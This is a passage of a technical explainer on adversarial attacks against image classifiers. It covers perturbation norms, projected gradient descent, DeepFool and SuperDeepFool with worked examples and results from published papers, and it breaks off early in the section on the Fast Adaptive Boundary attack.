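# DeepFool, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, Wasserstein attacks and the Shadow attack: how they work and what each one tests

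## What an adversarial attack computes, and how its strength is measured

An adversarial attack is an algorithm that alters an input so that a trained classifier mislabels it. The altered input is an adversarial example if a person would still label it as before, and the difference between it and the original is the perturbation. Most of the research concerns images. The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), in which an image classifier labels a photograph as a panda. After a change to the pixel values about as large as the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, the classifier labels the photograph as a gibbon with high confidence.

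Some researchers build attacks because they expect real attackers, such as people trying to get malware past a detector. Others use them to test the worst case, because an attack searches directly for failures that random tests can miss. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, which will almost certainly pass a million random tests.

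The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which raises the classifier's error step by step within a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. Four other families of attack work differently. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) approximates the classifier by a linear function and steps to the nearest point where the approximation's label changes. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces an attack that takes similar steps but pulls each one back towards the original image. Wasserstein attacks measure a change by how far brightness moves across the image. The Shadow attack targets classifiers that issue guarantees of robustness and makes them issue one for a wrong label.

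### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, with one number per pixel in a grey image and three per pixel in a colour image. A classifier is a function f that takes these numbers and returns a score, called a logit, for each class. The predicted label is the class with the highest logit. A final function, softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which serve as probabilities. Softmax keeps the logits in the same order, so it doesn't change the predicted label.

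The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are equal. Suppose an image gets a logit of 4.1 for "cat", 3.8 for "dog" and much less for every other class. A perturbation that lowers the "cat" logit by 0.2 and raises the "dog" logit by 0.2 moves the image across the boundary, and the label becomes "dog".

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear score to explain why an invisible change can alter a model's output. A linear score multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If every value moves by a tiny amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of values. With 3,072 values, an average weight of 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the score rises by about 3, even though each value moves by at most a hundredth of its range. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues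 argue that they are close enough to linear for small changes to add up in the same way.

Three datasets recur in the experiments:

- MNIST holds small grey images of handwritten digits, in ten classes.
- CIFAR-10 holds colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 values each), also in ten classes.
- ImageNet holds larger photographs, in 1,000 classes.

### The size of a perturbation

Researchers usually measure a perturbation δ with an ℓp norm. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squared changes), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. Take an image of four pixels and the perturbation δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0.12):

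- ℓ1: 0.03 + 0.04 + 0 + 0.12 = 0.19
- ℓ2: √(0.0009 + 0.0016 + 0 + 0.0144) = √0.0169 = 0.13
- ℓ∞: 0.12

The three norms are close in this example because the image is so small, but they can differ widely on a CIFAR-10 image. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of only 0.031, but an ℓ2 norm of 1.74 and an ℓ1 norm of about 96. Changing a single value by 1.0 gives a norm of 1 under all three. Evaluators commonly allow an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255, an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 or an ℓ1 norm of 12 on this dataset, so the first perturbation is allowed only under ℓ∞ and the second only under ℓ1. A claim that a model is robust therefore means little unless the norm is specified.

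*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) follows earlier work in treating these norms as reasonable approximations of how different two images look to a person, though it grants that no distance measure is perfect. Carlini and colleagues accept that a model can resist small ℓp perturbations and still be vulnerable to realistic attackers, but they hold that a model that fails even this test will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too.

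### Two problems an attack can solve

An attacker wants the classifier to give a wrong label and the perturbation to be small, but a smaller perturbation is less likely to change the label. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by how they handle this trade-off. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label. A fixed-budget attack looks for the perturbation that makes the error as large as possible without exceeding a set size ε, called the budget. In the table, x is the original image, y is its true label, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the true label. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y.

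| | Minimum-norm attack | Fixed-budget attack |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | minimise ‖δ‖ₚ | maximise L(x + δ, y) |
| Condition | the label of x + δ differs from y | ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε |
| Valid image | every value of x + δ lies in [0, 1] | every value of x + δ lies in [0, 1] |
| Result for one image | a distance | success or failure at ε |

The Carlini-Wagner attack, for years a common choice for ℓ2, belongs in the left column. It replaces the condition on the label with a penalty (a Lagrangian relaxation), adds that penalty to the quantity being minimised, and runs gradient descent on the sum.

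The last row of the table matters most for evaluation. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after an attack within a given budget. Suppose a minimum-norm attack on five images returns the distances 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1, where 0 means the classifier got the image wrong before the attack. At a budget of 0.3, three images are still classified correctly, so robust accuracy is 60%. It falls to 40% at 0.5 and 20% at 1.0. Sorting the distances gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget without running the attack again. A fixed-budget attack needs a new run for every budget, because success at 0.5 doesn't show whether 0.3 would have been enough, and failure at 0.5 doesn't show what happens at 0.7. Carlini and colleagues note that a binary search over budgets for each image saves some of this work.

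The minimum-norm problem is NP-hard for neural networks, according to Croce and Hein, and exact solvers do not scale to large ones. An attack is a heuristic that finds a perturbation that changes the model's prediction, but a smaller one may exist. The distance it reports is therefore an upper bound on the true minimum, and robust accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

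### Projected gradient descent

PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. Computing this gradient requires white-box access, which *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) defines as full access to the target model, including its architecture, parameters, loss function and gradients. A black-box attacker may see only the logits or the final label, or may have to craft adversarial examples on another model and hope that they also fool the target. Evaluations usually assume white-box access, just as cryptographers assume a public algorithm, because a defence that works only while its design stays secret is weak.

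The simplest use of the gradient is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. It moves every pixel value by the full budget ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient, and stops after that single step. PGD takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update for an ℓ∞ budget as

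xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the allowed set. One run goes like this:

1. Start at a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Raise by α each pixel value whose gradient is positive, and lower by α each one whose gradient is negative.
4. Project: if a value has moved more than ε from the original, set it back to the limit, and keep it within the valid pixel range.
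5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then perhaps begin again from another random point.

With a budget of 8, a pixel whose value is 120 on the 0 to 255 scale may range from 112 to 128. If the run starts at 123 with a step size of 2 and the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 125, 127 and then 129, which the projection cuts back to 128.

The amount of computation used in the attack greatly affects the result. Mądry and colleagues measured the following accuracies on two networks they had trained to resist PGD, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10.

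| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

Each column shows different attacks on the same network. Every figure is a valid upper bound, and each is tighter than the one before.

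These networks were trained with adversarial training, which picks the parameters that give the lowest average loss on the worst perturbed version of each training image, rather than on the original images. Every training step therefore includes an attack, and the network's robustness depends on which attack is used. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on examples from the fast gradient sign method and cut the error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that, at larger budgets, networks trained this way overfit to the one-step examples and had no resistance to PGD. Networks trained against PGD were far more robust.

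### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies only on gradients of the loss, though they said PGD could miss a rare, much worse perturbation. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports that a gradient-free attack on an adversarially trained MNIST classifier gave a robust accuracy more than 22 percentage points below PGD's figure. PGD had therefore overestimated that classifier's robustness, but the conjecture may still hold because it covers only gradient-based attacks.

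Gradient masking is a common cause of these failures. A model's gradients are useless or misleading for an attack, although adversarial examples exist nearby. Even rescaling the logits can cause it. Multiplying them all by a large constant leaves every label unchanged but pushes the softmax probability of the top class to almost exactly 1. The cross-entropy loss is then almost flat, and the gradient that PGD follows vanishes, as Croce and Hein observe. Other defences mask gradients by using operations that have no derivative or by adding randomness.

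In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences presented at ICLR 2018 as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. Using attacks adapted to each, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. The Carlini-Wagner attack had already broken defensive distillation, succeeding on 100% of images, although distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

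Something is wrong with the attack if one step does better than many, if black-box attacks beat white-box ones, if random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed, or if a larger budget does not bring more successes. Mądry and colleagues cite a paper that reported 70% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.7, which is impossible because a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image uniform grey. Passing all of these checks does not prove that a defence works. As Athalye and colleagues point out, a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, so a single successful attack is enough to refute the defence.

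A certified defence proves, for one input at a time, that no perturbation up to a stated size, the certified radius, changes the predicted label. That label may still be wrong, and the defence may fail to certify the next input.

### How evaluators use attacks now

Few evaluators now rely on a single attack. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models using AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes FAB. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) describe AutoAttack as the de facto standard. They ran it on 30 robust models, using 1,000 images for each. The best model on CIFAR-10 kept 67.8% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 under a weaker attack. The best on ImageNet kept 53.9% at half that budget.

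Scionis and colleagues object to ranking models at a single budget. When they varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places in the ranking. They propose using sets of minimum-norm attacks to obtain the whole curve of accuracy against budget, and scoring each model by the area under it. The model that scored first under ℓ∞ was 16th under ℓ2. Their attacks are all white-box and gradient-based, however, and they acknowledge that a defence that masks its gradients would still appear more robust than it is.

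The attacks also need checking. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) complain in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that researchers test attacks on mismatched models, with unverified code and unequal amounts of computation. An attack that looks weak in such a comparison may just be badly implemented, and a defence that withstood it may have scored well only because of the same bug.

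## DeepFool: stepping to the nearest linearised boundary

DeepFool is a minimum-norm attack, so it returns a distance for each image. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed it in 2015, the existing ways to measure that distance were either inaccurate or slow. The fast gradient sign method took milliseconds but returned perturbations several times longer than necessary. An older optimisation method by Szegedy and colleagues returned short perturbations but needed more than two seconds per image on a tiny network and more than fifty on a larger one. DeepFool finds perturbations at least as short in about a second or less. At each step, it replaces the classifier with a linear approximation, for which the shortest perturbation has an exact formula.

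### The distance to a flat boundary

For a classifier with two classes, let g(x) be the rival class's score minus the current class's score. The label stays the same while g is negative and changes when g reaches 0. Suppose first that g is linear, so g(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The points where g = 0 form a hyperplane, which is a line if x has two features and a plane if it has three.

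A perturbation r changes g by w·r, so it reaches the hyperplane when w·r = −g(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·r can be no larger than ‖w‖₂‖r‖₂, and it gets that large only if r points in the same direction as w. The shortest perturbation therefore runs along w:

r = −g(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

‖r‖₂ = |g(x)| / ‖w‖₂

The step r is the perpendicular vector from the image to the hyperplane. Its length is the gap between the scores divided by the maximum rate at which that gap shrinks per unit of distance moved.

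Because of that division, multiplying all the logits by a constant does not change a DeepFool step computed from them. The gap and the weights scale by the same factor, which cancels. By contrast, PGD on the cross-entropy loss can stall after such a rescaling, as the previous section explained.

### Following a curved boundary

A neural network's score difference is not linear, so DeepFool approximates it near the current point by its tangent, g(x + r) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·r. The gradient ∇g(x) replaces w in the formula. DeepFool moves to the nearest point where the tangent equals 0 and checks the label. If the label hasn't changed, it computes a new tangent there and moves again.

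An example with two inputs shows what can go wrong. Suppose g(x, y) = x² + 4y² − 4, so the boundary is an ellipse, and the attack starts inside it at (1, 0.5).

1. The score difference is 1 + 1 − 4 = −2.
2. The gradient is (2x, 8y) = (2, 4), and its squared length is 20.
3. The step is (2/20) · (2, 4) = (0.2, 0.4).
4. The new point is (1.2, 0.9), where g = 1.44 + 3.24 − 4 = 0.68.

The label has changed, so DeepFool stops after one step with a perturbation of length √0.2 ≈ 0.447. The nearest point on the ellipse is about (1.111, 0.832), at a distance of 0.350, so DeepFool's perturbation is 28% longer than necessary.

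The excess has two causes. First, this g curves upwards, so its tangent underestimates it everywhere, and the real boundary is closer than the linearised one. Second, DeepFool's direction is slightly wrong. It followed the gradient at the starting point, which rises two units in y for each unit in x, whereas the shortest path rises about three.

### The overshoot and the stopping rule

When the attack starts outside the ellipse, at (2, 1), it has the opposite problem. It has to reduce g from 4 to 0, and every step falls a little short of the boundary.

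| Steps taken | Point | g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 4 |
| 1 | (1.8, 0.6) | 0.68 |
| 2 | (1.732, 0.509) | 0.038 |
| 3 | (1.727, 0.504) | 0.00013 |

The point gets extremely close to the boundary, but in exact arithmetic it would never cross it, so the label would never change. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the final perturbation by 1 + η, with η = 0.02 in their experiments. In this example, the total perturbation after three steps has length 0.566. Multiplying it by 1.02 increases the length to 0.577 and moves the point across the boundary, to where g is about −0.058. The true minimum is 0.558, so this time DeepFool comes within 4% of it, even with the overshoot.

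From (1, 0.5), the overshoot was unnecessary and only lengthened the perturbation from 0.447 to 0.456. DeepFool applies it anyway. It stops as soon as the label changes and does not go back to find where the last step crossed the boundary.

CleverHans, an early library of standard attack implementations, also stops DeepFool after a maximum number of iterations or when the updates become vanishingly small, according to Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*. They also note that DeepFool is untargeted, meaning the attacker can make the classifier leave the original class but cannot choose the new one.

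### Choosing among many classes

With more than two classes there is one score difference for each rival k, gₖ(x) = fₖ(x) − f꜀(x), where c is the label the classifier gave the original image. Each has its own linearised boundary, and together these planes enclose a region shaped like a cut gem, inside which the approximate classifier keeps the label c. DeepFool computes the distance to every face,

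dₖ = |gₖ(x)| / ‖∇gₖ(x)‖₂

and steps to the nearest one.

The nearest face may not belong to the class with the second-highest score. If an image gets a logit of 4.1 for "cat", 3.8 for "dog" and 3.0 for "deer", the nearest face could still belong to "deer".

| Rival class | Score gap | Length of ∇gₖ | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Deer | 1.1 | 2.75 | 0.40 |

"Dog" is the runner-up, but "deer" is closer because the gap between its score and the current class's score shrinks faster as the image changes. DeepFool steps towards "deer" and then recomputes all the distances at the new point, so the class it heads for can change between steps.

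The comparison requires a gradient for every class considered, so it takes far more computation with ImageNet's thousand classes than with ten. CleverHans lets the user limit how many classes DeepFool tests, but this may leave out the class with the nearest boundary.

The starting label c is the classifier's prediction, which may be wrong. In that case, DeepFool measures how far the image is from leaving the wrong class. To compute robust accuracy, an evaluator has to set the distance for such images to 0.

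### Other norms

The same argument works for any ℓp norm if Hölder's inequality replaces Cauchy–Schwarz. It says that |w·r| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖r‖ₚ, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and ‖·‖_q is called the dual norm. The distance to a hyperplane becomes |g(x)| / ‖w‖_q, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the step that attains it as

r = |g(x)| / ‖w‖_q^q · |w|^(q−1) ⊙ sign(w)

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. For ℓ∞ the dual norm is ℓ1, and the step moves every value by the same amount, |g(x)| / ‖w‖₁, up or down according to the sign of its weight. This is the move that the fast gradient sign method makes, but here the score gap sets its size instead of the user. For ℓ1 the dual norm is ℓ∞, and the whole change goes into the input with the largest weight.

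In the ellipse example, the first step from (1, 0.5) looks like this in each norm:

| Norm | First step | Lands at | Size of the step | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (0, 0.5) | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.366 |
| ℓ2 | (0.2, 0.4) | (1.2, 0.9) | 0.447 | 0.350 |
| ℓ∞ | (0.333, 0.333) | (1.333, 0.833) | 0.333 | 0.272 |

None of these formulas keeps pixels within their valid range. This rarely matters for ℓ2 and ℓ∞, because the change to each pixel is small, but ℓ1 changes are large enough that clipping them usually undoes the attack. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, ran the ℓ1 version on an ImageNet classifier and fooled it on almost 100% of images while changing an average of 0.037% of the pixels. When they clipped the results to valid pixel values, the success rate fell to 13%, and clipping at every iteration did not help. In the ellipse example, if y could not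 exceed 0.8, clipping would move the ℓ1 result from (1, 1) to (1, 0.8), where g = −0.44 and the label is unchanged.

The SparseFool attack uses ordinary ℓ2 DeepFool to find a nearby boundary point, then changes one coordinate at a time, within the valid range, until it reaches the plane that approximates the boundary at that point.

### A relative of Newton's method

Newton's method finds a root of a function of one variable by following the tangent to where it reaches zero, x ← x − f(x)/f′(x), and repeating. DeepFool applies this to g(x) = 0. Because this is a single equation with thousands of unknowns, the tangent reaches zero on a hyperplane, and DeepFool steps to the closest point on it. Numerical analysts call this the normal flow method. It converges as fast as Newton's method. In the run from (2, 1), g fell from 0.68 to 0.038 and then to 0.00013.

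The two-class version is also gradient descent with a step size that the algorithm sets automatically. PGD requires the user to choose a step size and the Carlini-Wagner attack needs a weight for its penalty, but DeepFool needs neither.

The drawback of Newton's method is that it may not find the nearest root. Each DeepFool step is the shortest route from the current point to the current approximation of the boundary. After the first step, the calculation doesn't use the original image, so a series of short steps in different directions can add up to a detour. DeepFool can also step towards the wrong class, because a boundary that is close in the first linear approximation may curve away. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that the procedure is greedy and may not converge to the smallest perturbation, though they found its perturbations very small in practice. The Fast Adaptive Boundary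 attack limits such detours by pulling its steps towards the original image.

*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) proves that, with two classes, DeepFool's steps converge to a boundary point if one lies close enough to the start and if, in that neighbourhood, the gradient changes slowly and stays well away from zero. The proof does not show that this is the nearest boundary point.

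### The original experiments

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested six networks, all small or outdated by current standards. For each image, they divided the length of the perturbation by the length of the image, then averaged this ratio over the test set. An average of 0.02 means that perturbations were on average 2% as long as the images. The table gives this average and the time needed per image.

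| Network and dataset | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 in 110 ms | 1.0 in 20 ms | 0.25 in over 4 s |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 in 50 ms | 0.39 in 10 ms | 0.12 in over 2 s |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 in 1,100 ms | 0.12 in 180 ms | 0.024 in over 50 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 in 220 ms | 0.13 in 50 ms | 0.039 in over 7 s |
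| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 in 510 ms | 0.035 in 50 ms | – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 in 800 ms | 0.047 in 80 ms | – |

The ImageNet runs used a graphics card and the others a laptop, so the times are comparable only within a row. DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. Its perturbations were only 4% to 23% shorter than those from Szegedy and colleagues' method, so its main gain over that method was speed. On GoogLeNet, the perturbations that changed the predicted class were on average about one five-hundredth as long as the image.

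The comparison with the fast gradient sign method somewhat favours DeepFool. The researchers used a single ε for that method across the whole dataset, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of the images, so many images received a larger perturbation than necessary. It is also an ℓ∞ method, and the table measures ℓ2. When the researchers measured both methods in ℓ∞, the gap narrowed, but DeepFool's perturbations were still clearly smaller, at 0.10 against 0.26 for LeNet on MNIST and 0.015 against 0.028 for LeNet on CIFAR-10.

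### Fine-tuning on the wrong perturbations

The paper's most surprising result came from training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and trained each for five more passes through the data, at half the learning rate, using only perturbed images. DeepFool's examples raised the robustness of the MNIST networks by 50% and that of the Network in Network model by about 40%. Examples from the fast gradient sign method lowered robustness in some cases. They also made all four networks worse on ordinary test images, as these error rates show:

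| Network and dataset | Trained further on original images | On DeepFool examples | On fast gradient sign examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

Their explanation was that the fast gradient sign perturbations were too large. A "1" pushed far enough towards "7" starts to look like a 7 even to a person, so training a network to call it a 1 teaches it something false. To test this, they trained a network on DeepFool perturbations multiplied by 1, 2 and 3. Robustness fell as the multiplier rose, which supports the explanation.

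Goodfellow and colleagues had reported the opposite effect for the fast gradient sign method, with adversarial training lowering the error on ordinary MNIST images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attributed this to a different set-up, since Goodfellow's group had changed the loss function instead of only training an existing network further on perturbed images.

In a last experiment, the researchers trained the Network in Network model further on fast gradient sign examples, at a tenth of the original learning rate, and tracked its robustness with both the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool. The fast gradient sign measurements overstated the benefit of the training and did not show a loss of robustness after the first pass, which the DeepFool measurements did show. An inaccurate attack can therefore mislead researchers about whether a defence helps.

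The same objection applies to the paper's gains. The paper used DeepFool to measure the robustness of networks trained on DeepFool's examples, and a network can learn to resist one attack without becoming robust in general. Mądry and colleagues later found this with one-step attacks. The 50% improvement is weak evidence by present standards. The damage from oversized perturbations is easier to accept because it also appeared in the test errors.

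### SuperDeepFool: correcting the direction

The line from an image to the nearest boundary point meets the boundary at a right angle. At any other angle, moving the point along the boundary in one direction would shorten the line.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues checked whether DeepFool's results have these properties and found that they often have neither. They shrank DeepFool's perturbations for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The share of fooled images dropped sharply only at around 90% of the full length, so many perturbations had gone well past the boundary. They then measured the cosine of the angle between each perturbation and the gradient at the point it reached, which should be 1. It was 0.89 on the small LeNet network and 0.14, an angle of about 82 degrees, on the deeper ResNet-18.

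SuperDeepFool adds a step that corrects the direction. Let x₀ be the original image, x̃ the point DeepFool has reached, and w the gradient of the score difference at x̃. The new point is

x = x₀ + ((x̃ − x₀)·w / ‖w‖₂²) · w

This step keeps the part of the perturbation that runs along w and discards the rest, so it changes nothing if the perturbation already runs along w.

In the ellipse example, DeepFool went from (1, 0.5) to (1.2, 0.9).

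1. The gradient at (1.2, 0.9) is w = (2.4, 7.2), with squared length 57.6.
2. The dot product of the perturbation (0.2, 0.4) with w is 0.48 + 2.88 = 3.36.
3. The corrected perturbation is (3.36/57.6) · (2.4, 7.2) = (0.14, 0.42), which leads to (1.14, 0.92).
4. At that point g ≈ 0.685, so the label is still changed and the loop ends.

The correction alone barely helps, since the new perturbation has length 0.443. But following it with a line search, which shrinks the perturbation until it only just crosses the boundary, reduces the length to about 0.350, matching the true minimum to three decimal places.

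A line search along DeepFool's original direction would have given 0.353. That direction was only about 8 degrees off, so nearly all the excess in this example came from overshooting. On real networks, the direction can matter far more than the overshoot. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that a line search cut DeepFool's perturbation from 0.19 to 0.16, whereas SuperDeepFool reached 0.10 without a line search and 0.09 with one.

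The two kinds of step can alternate in various ways. The researchers compared them on a small CIFAR-10 network, counting the gradient computations per image:

| Method | Median ℓ2 perturbation | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.15 | 14 |
| One DeepFool step, then one correction | 0.13 | 22 |
| One DeepFool step, then three corrections | 0.14 | 26 |
| Three DeepFool steps, then one correction | 0.11 | 30 |
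| DeepFool until the label changes, then one correction | 0.10 | 32 |

They adopted the last version and named it SuperDeepFool. If the corrected point has fallen back into the original class, DeepFool runs again from there. They speculate that this version performs best because extra corrections can do harm. Each correction multiplies the perturbation's length by the cosine of its angle to the gradient, so repeated corrections can pull the point back towards the original image, in the worst case all the way.

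### What the correction gains and costs

The difference is bigger on larger networks. The next table gives median ℓ2 perturbations, with the number of gradients in brackets. The last column shows the smallest median from five competing attacks, and the lowest gradient count among those that tied.

| Model | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 0.26 (14) | 0.09 (25) | 0.10 (100) |
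| ImageNet, standard training | 0.31 (23) | 0.09 (37) | 0.10 (100) |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 1.36 (34) | 0.80 (49) | 0.81 (900) |
| MNIST, robust training | 5.31 (43) | 1.37 (52) | 1.26 (1,000) |

SuperDeepFool needed roughly 20% to 80% more gradients than DeepFool and cut the perturbation by 41% to 74%. Its advantage over the strongest competing attacks is mostly speed. On the standard CIFAR-10 network it took 0.48 seconds, while the next fastest attack took 1.42. On the MNIST network, ALMA, an augmented Lagrangian attack, found a shorter perturbation but needed about twenty times the computation. DeepFool had its lowest success rate on that network, at 93.4% of images. Gradient counts depend on how each attack is configured, so AttackBench compares attacks under equal query budgets.

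An inaccurate distance can distort conclusions about network design. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image. Measured with DeepFool, the median distance to the boundary more than doubled with pooling, from 0.40 to 0.90. Measured with SuperDeepFool, it rose from 0.16 to 0.21. Pooling probably helps a little, but most of the increase measured with DeepFool arose because DeepFool was less accurate on the pooled network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had criticised the fast gradient sign method for the same problem in 2015.

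SuperDeepFool is also fast enough for adversarial training. The researchers trained a CIFAR-10 network on its examples and compared it with a published network trained on examples from DDN, another minimum-norm attack. The SuperDeepFool-trained network had higher accuracy on ordinary images (90.8% compared with 89.0%), and SuperDeepFool needed a larger median perturbation to fool it (1.01 compared with 0.73). Its advantage in robust accuracy under AutoAttack was small at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 (68.1% compared with 67.5%) but larger at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (38.1% compared with 29.6%). The researchers also tested SuperDeepFool as a faster component of AutoAttack.

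Several of DeepFool's limits remain. The researchers have convergence results for each kind of step but none for the combination, and they can't guarantee that the attack finds the true minimum. Their targeted version succeeded on 98.2% of images, and they don't know why it failed on the rest. An ℓ∞ version also beat DeepFool on two robust CIFAR-10 networks, with medians of 0.019 against 0.031 and 0.027 against 0.043, but they describe this extension as largely unexplored. Both attacks follow gradients, so a defence that masks its gradients can defeat them. An evaluator who suspects masking has to adapt the attack to the defence, and geometric attacks have no standard method for this.

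### Where DeepFool is used now

DeepFool is now used less to measure robustness. Scionis and colleagues included seven minimum-norm attacks in their 2026 evaluation, but not DeepFool or SuperDeepFool. However, one of the seven, a minimum-norm version of PGD that they designed, still uses DeepFool's central formula. It sets its initial search radius from a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, using the dual norm of the gradient.

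DeepFool remains popular as a way to reach the boundary with little computation. An early application was the search for a single perturbation that works on most images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) used DeepFool to find the extra push each training image needed and added these up within a size limit. The result fooled one ImageNet classifier on 93.7% of unseen images.

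More recent papers use DeepFool for other purposes. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a defence that runs DeepFool on inputs already identified as adversarial. These inputs often lie just outside the true class, so moving them across the nearest boundary has a good chance of restoring the right label. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) uses DeepFool, with the original overshoot of 0.02, to move data points towards the boundary and so manipulate scores meant to measure how far a model has memorised them.

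Some studies still use DeepFool to measure robustness, and their results need careful interpretation. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) reports worst-case robustness from DeepFool, both for adversarially trained networks and for defences that compress the image or reduce its colour depth. Such defences can mask gradients, so a large DeepFool distance may only mean that the attack missed a smaller perturbation. DeepFool is a greedy method that gives only an upper bound on the smallest adversarial perturbation, so "worst case" is too strong a term for its results.

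*Towards Quantum Enhanced Adversarial Robustness with Rydberg Reservoir Learning* (2025) turns DeepFool into a fixed-budget attack by scaling down any perturbation that exceeds ε. This is a weak test because a perturbation that only just reached the boundary will normally fall short of it once scaled down. The attack therefore succeeds on few images beyond those whose DeepFool distance was already below ε. PGD would instead use the whole budget to search for a different perturbation that crosses the boundary.

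*SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (2025), a paper on vehicle networks, reports that DeepFool's steps can become too large on recurrent networks, which process signals in sequence. It attributes this to exploding gradients, and its fix is to clip the gradient and multiply each step by a scaling factor. That explanation is doubtful, because the length of a DeepFool step is the score gap divided by the length of the gradient, so a huge gradient makes the step shorter. Long steps come from very flat regions, where the gradient is small. A more likely cause is the paper's own change to speed up the attack, which makes each iteration add the whole accumulated perturbation to the signal, including the parts that earlier iterations had already added.

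## The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack: staying close to the original input

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) uses the same linear approximation as DeepFool but returns much shorter perturbations. DeepFool clips each step to the valid pixel range only after taking it, does not use the original image after the first step, and stops at the first point with a wrong label. Croce and Hein designed FAB to fix all three problems. In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) had independently made a similar criticism, that DeepFool neither minimises the size of the perturbation nor follows the boundary after reaching it.

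FAB is a white-box, minimum-norm attack for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

### Projecting onto the boundary inside the pixel range

Each iteration of FAB begins as in DeepFool, by finding the nearest linearised boundary, which is a hyperplane. DeepFool then steps to that hyperplane and clips the result to the valid range, whereas FAB computes the nearest point that is both on the hyperplane and within the valid range.

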